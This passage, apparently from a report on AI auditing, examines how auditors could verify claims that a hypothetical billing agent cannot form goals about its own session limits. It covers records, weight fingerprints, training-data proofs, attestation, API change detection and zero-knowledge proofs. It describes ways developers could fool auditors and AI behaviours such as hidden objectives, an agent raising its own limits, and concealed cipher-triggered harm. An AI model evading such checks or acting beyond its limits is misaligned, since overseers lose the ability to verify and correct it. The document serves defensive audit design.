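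Those reports need complete transcripts. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company deleted the surrounding conversations on its usual schedule before anyone investigated. For the billing agent, the deleted conversations might include the customer's message that supplied the goal, and without it the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had formed the goal unprompted. Under METR's template, developers would provide the inputs that led to a serious incident and data on near misses, and would keep such records for at least five years.

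Outside investigators may have little to work from except the developer's records. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

### What audit lists and public documents leave out

The two lists of audit requirements cover much of what the billing agent's auditor needs, but they have similar gaps. Gomez and colleagues include filter logs, test reports, incident reports and saved versions of the weights, but the weights are only for checking that the released model is the one that was tested. Their table has no entry for reward records or discarded runs. Owotogbe and colleagues cover the origin of data, logging and reassessment, but not checkpoints, reward records or the effort put into elicitation.

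These omissions make sense because the lists are for robustness audits, which test whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change. Each test the system passes is direct evidence that it does. The evidence for an inability claim is that something did not happen, so the auditor has to know how hard the testers tried to make it happen.

Public documents contain less than the records an auditor needs. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared leading developers' model documents from late 2025. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, including tests for deception and red-teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the behaviour of the whole system in the most depth, including investigations of reward hacking. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated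 on refusals and resistance to attack. These sections would help an auditor decide what to ask, but the auditor would still need records such as measured miss rates and the reward log.

In 2026, developers have again published conclusions without most of the underlying records. A reported success, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on Google's awareness challenges, can weaken an inability claim without those records, but the weight of a reported failure depends on the runs and effort behind it. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report relied partly on examples that the public version left out. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an auditor learns less from a model card than from full documentation of training and testing. Much of this material has to stay confidential, so these omissions are mainly a reason for caution when judging an inability claim from public documents alone.

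### Whether records can prove an inability

A sceptic could object that these records prove only that the developer followed a process. Even if the filter worked as described and every test was logged, the agent may still be able to work out that a session limit applies to it. Auditors in other fields ask whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Auditors of the billing agent would also have to ask whether a working filter is enough to keep the capability out, which the logs cannot show.

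The objection is correct about records on their own, but records also help an auditor judge how likely the capability was before testing. In the earlier example, an agent with the capability would fail the test 20% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability of the capability from 30% to about 8%. If the data records and checkpoints justify starting at 10%, the same failure lowers it to about 2%. If an early checkpoint had the capability, the auditor might start at 70% and would end at about 32%, or higher if later training also made the capability harder to find. The starting figures are judgements, but without the records the auditor would have little basis for choosing among them.

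An auditor can also use the records to decide what to test. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only send it queries. The first team uncovered an objective that the model's makers had hidden in it, and the second did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the contest does not show how much each helped. For the billing agent, though, the data has a clear use. If the auditor's sample of missed documents is full of forum posts about raising rate limits, the next test should be about rate limits.

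All of this assumes that the records exist and are genuine, and showing that they are genuine needs separate proof. A developer that decides only after training to claim that its system can't form goals about how it is run can still write down its configuration and rerun its tests, but it can't recover deleted checkpoints or discarded runs.

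## Whether the deployed system is still the one that was audited

The developer of the hypothetical billing agent could give the auditor edited logs, or show the auditor one model while customers used another. Even if everything was genuine during the audit, the developer might change the agent afterward. The auditor therefore needs ways to authenticate the records and the running system, and rules for deciding when a change means the finding no longer applies.

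### Fingerprints of files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight out of 30 billion gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. During the audit, the auditor computes and keeps the fingerprint of the agent's 60-gigabyte weight file. Anyone with access to the file in use can later repeat the calculation, which takes minutes.

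The auditor can also use fingerprints to detect any later change to logs and checkpoints, if the developer sends a fingerprint of each one on the day it is created. This would not detect a log that was false when the developer wrote it.

A matching fingerprint proves only that two weight files are identical, not that the system serving customers runs that file. The agent's memory, instructions and tools lie outside the weight file and can supply what the weights lack, so the auditor should also fingerprint the instructions, tool descriptions and scaffold code. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the model.

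### Proving which data trained the model

An unaltered training log may still list the wrong data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of proving to an outsider which data produced a set of weights, and proposed a procedure:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the whole training set and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would change both, so the developer can't easily construct a more innocent dataset that fits the finished model.
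2. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
3. For a sample of documents, the auditor subtracts the model's loss on the document from its average loss on text kept out of training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, so the difference should peak at the next checkpoint.
4. The auditor repeats parts of the training and checks that the resulting weights are close to the reported ones. They will not match exactly, because processors introduce small random differences.

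In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the third step exposed a false training history that joined two separate runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests require 1.3% as much computing power as training, not counting any repeated training.

The procedure is much better at catching data that a developer falsely claims to have used than data the developer used but hid. The auditor can't check whether the model memorised a document that nobody disclosed. Repeating part of the training can reveal hidden data, but only if the auditor chooses a part that used it. This is a serious weakness when checking the billing developer's claim that certain documents were not in the training data.

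Suppose the developer saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints while training on 500 billion tokens, and secretly added 20 million tokens about AI systems between two of them. Those tokens would add 0.8% to that stretch of training, while the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5%. An auditor who repeated ten randomly chosen stretches would have only a 5% chance of including the altered one. A large addition causes a suspicious jump in the weights, but a modest one may not. The procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist in advance.

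### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware attestation connects a fingerprint to a running machine. When the server starts, it loads the model into a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware fingerprints the software it loads there, and that software can fingerprint the weights. The processor signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. A customer or auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprints with those from the audit.

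Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, it fell by 15%. The slowdown could be different for a larger model spread over several processors.

Attestation covers only the machine that signs, so it leaves out any memory store or tool on another server. The developer could also keep one attested server for the auditor and send customers elsewhere, so each customer's software should check the signature whenever it connects. Outsiders must also be able to inspect the software that the fingerprint identifies, which is why Cai and colleagues call for open-source components. Anyone who extracts the signing key could sign a false statement, and a developer with physical possession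 of the server has a good opportunity to extract it.

### Testing the model through its interface

An outsider who can only send queries can look for signs that a model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies from a service with replies from a trusted copy of the model to test whether both sets could have come from the same model. With about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting alterations such as compression. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. The test could detect training on computer code from the model's continuations of encyclopedia text, so an auditor does not have to guess the subject of the new training.

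Other tests need much less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the service gives for the first token of its reply. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the services the researchers reached reported these probabilities. The test was also much worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small add-on to the weights.

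*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The method searches for short prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. When an unchanged model was compared with one given a single extra step of fine-tuning, the changed model received the higher change score about 87% of the time. *KBF* (2026) instead compares answers to factual questions near the limit of what a model can answer correctly.

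These teams also tested commercial services, and all of them found differences.

| Test | What it compares | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Replies with those from the original weights | 11 of 31 services |
| Chauvin and colleagues, probabilities | The same service at different times | 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues, near-ties | The same service at different times | 8 of 53 services in 23 days |
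| *KBF* | Resellers with the model they claim to sell | 7 of 28 services |

A new processor or a different sampling setting can also cause a difference, and most of these tests can't identify the cause, so a difference does not prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate such ordinary variation from a provider secretly sending some queries to another model. Using 200 replies and a copy of the claimed model's weights, it detected the diversion of 10% of queries at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the diversion in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A billing developer quietly going back to last month's version would be a similar case.

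*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider can also recognise test queries and use the correct model only for those. The billing agent's auditor should therefore hide the tests among ordinary questions about bills. Even then, passing the tests would only suggest that the model is the same. They would probably not detect whether a customer had connected it to a memory store.

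### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the billing developer prove that a reply came from the audited weights without revealing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights. For each reply, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights generated it, and the customer checks the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately and links the layers with fingerprints, so many machines can share the work. If every reply needs a proof, the developer can't divert a customer's query to another model unnoticed.

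The main obstacle is the computing time needed to generate proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took about 2. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token. At 388 seconds per proof, proving one run in each of the billing agent's 100,000 daily sessions would keep about 450 machines busy around the clock. The 2026 paper proposes an alternative that takes milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption supported by experiments instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

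*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training. A proof for a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The billing agent's 500 billion training tokens contain nearly a billion 512-token segments, so an auditor could check only a sample.

In *NanoZK*'s protocol, the developer keeps both the weights and the input secret, so the proof alone would not reveal an extra instruction or a note from a memory store in the input. It also would not show whether the model can form goals about how it is run, because it shows only which weights produced the reply.

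### The version of Gemini 3 Pro that outsiders tested

Developers often keep training a model between its safety tests and its release. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said that outside groups had tested "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google judged from its own evaluations, in areas such as general capability, coding, languages and reasoning, that the final version's capabilities had not changed materially. Google had also run its full tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier version. As a precaution, it ran a few more on the final version and found too little evidence of change to justify repeating the assessment.

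This approach is reasonable for weapons knowledge, because a large gain would probably have shown up in the extra tests. It would be weaker support for an inability claim like the billing developer's, because a model could start to raise its own session limit without getting better at coding or languages. The outside testers' results also apply to the released model only if Google's judgement was right. The billing agent's auditor could avoid relying on such a judgement by repeating the session-limit test on the released version and recording that version's fingerprint.

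### How large a change must be

Under the rule in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google reassessed a later version if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added the condition that Google must also believe the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google looks for such improvements after each post-training run, using the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

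The new condition is the right one for an inability argument because it concerns whether the reasons for the conclusion still hold. But Google requires both conditions to be met. If a few hundred fine-tuning examples exposed a suppressed capability while general benchmark scores stayed the same, Google might never check whether those reasons still hold. The billing agent's auditor should require new tests if either condition is met.

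The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models set a much higher threshold for a different purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The billing agent's 10,000 permitted fine-tuning examples contain about 5 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 500 billion used to train the original model. To reach a third, a customer would need about 167 billion tokens, more than 33,000 times as many. Yet attacks with at most 128 examples undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

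The high threshold makes sense for assigning legal duties, since a low one would burden every small company that adapts a model. But it is useless for deciding whether an audit finding still holds, because a customer could stay far below it and still have a system that the auditor would no longer recognise.

### What a finding can promise in three deployments

An auditor can make the strongest claim when the developer runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. Attestation can link each session to the audited weights, and the developer can withdraw the agent if the finding lapses. The auditor can then say that this model, with these instructions and tools, failed every test of its ability to form goals about how it is run, and that it is still the one in service. The finding covers anything customers connect to the agent only if the auditor tested those same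 additions.

If the developer also sells fine-tuning, each customer may have a different model. With LoRA, the fingerprint of the original weights can still match even though an add-on has changed the agent's behaviour, so the auditor also needs a fingerprint of the add-on. The auditor can report only that no training they tried within the 10,000-example limit produced the capability. The developer can enforce that limit if it counts all of a customer's training together, so that the customer can't train on 10,000 examples and then on 10,000 more.

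Inspecting customers' training data is not enough. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes nine models that learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, from training data that was either harmless or encrypted. An add-on, which makes models report what they have learned, revealed the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of runs. The billing developer should run the session-limit test on every fine-tuned copy before a customer puts it into service, and could use such an add-on as an extra check.

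Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer enforce these limits. Users can still check a fingerprint to confirm that they have the audited file, but nobody can count the examples they train it on, force them to install a corrected version, or stop them from using the model when the finding expires after six months. For open weights, the finding can cover the released file and include an estimate of how much training it takes to undo the limit on forming goals with the methods known at the time, but it can't cover the systems people will build from that file.

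### When to audit the billing agent again

For the invented agent, hosted with customer fine-tuning, any of these events should suspend the finding until the auditor has investigated and repeated the relevant tests:

- The fingerprint of the original weights changes for any reason, including compression to save memory.
- The developer changes the instructions, tool descriptions or scaffold, or lets the agent work for longer in one session.
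- Someone adds a tool, a permission or a kind of memory that is not on the audited list.
- A customer's fine-tuning passes 10,000 examples in total, or a fine-tuned copy passes the session-limit test.
- An attestation check fails, or a test through the interface detects a lasting change that the developer can't explain.
- The developer discovers an error in its records, such as a batch of documents that bypassed the filter.
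- Researchers publish a better way to bring out hidden capabilities, or a similar model starts to pass the session-limit test.
- Six months have passed since the audit.
- The agent appears to act on its own operating conditions in real use, even once. If the transcript confirms that it formed such a goal within the claim's limits, the auditor should withdraw the finding.
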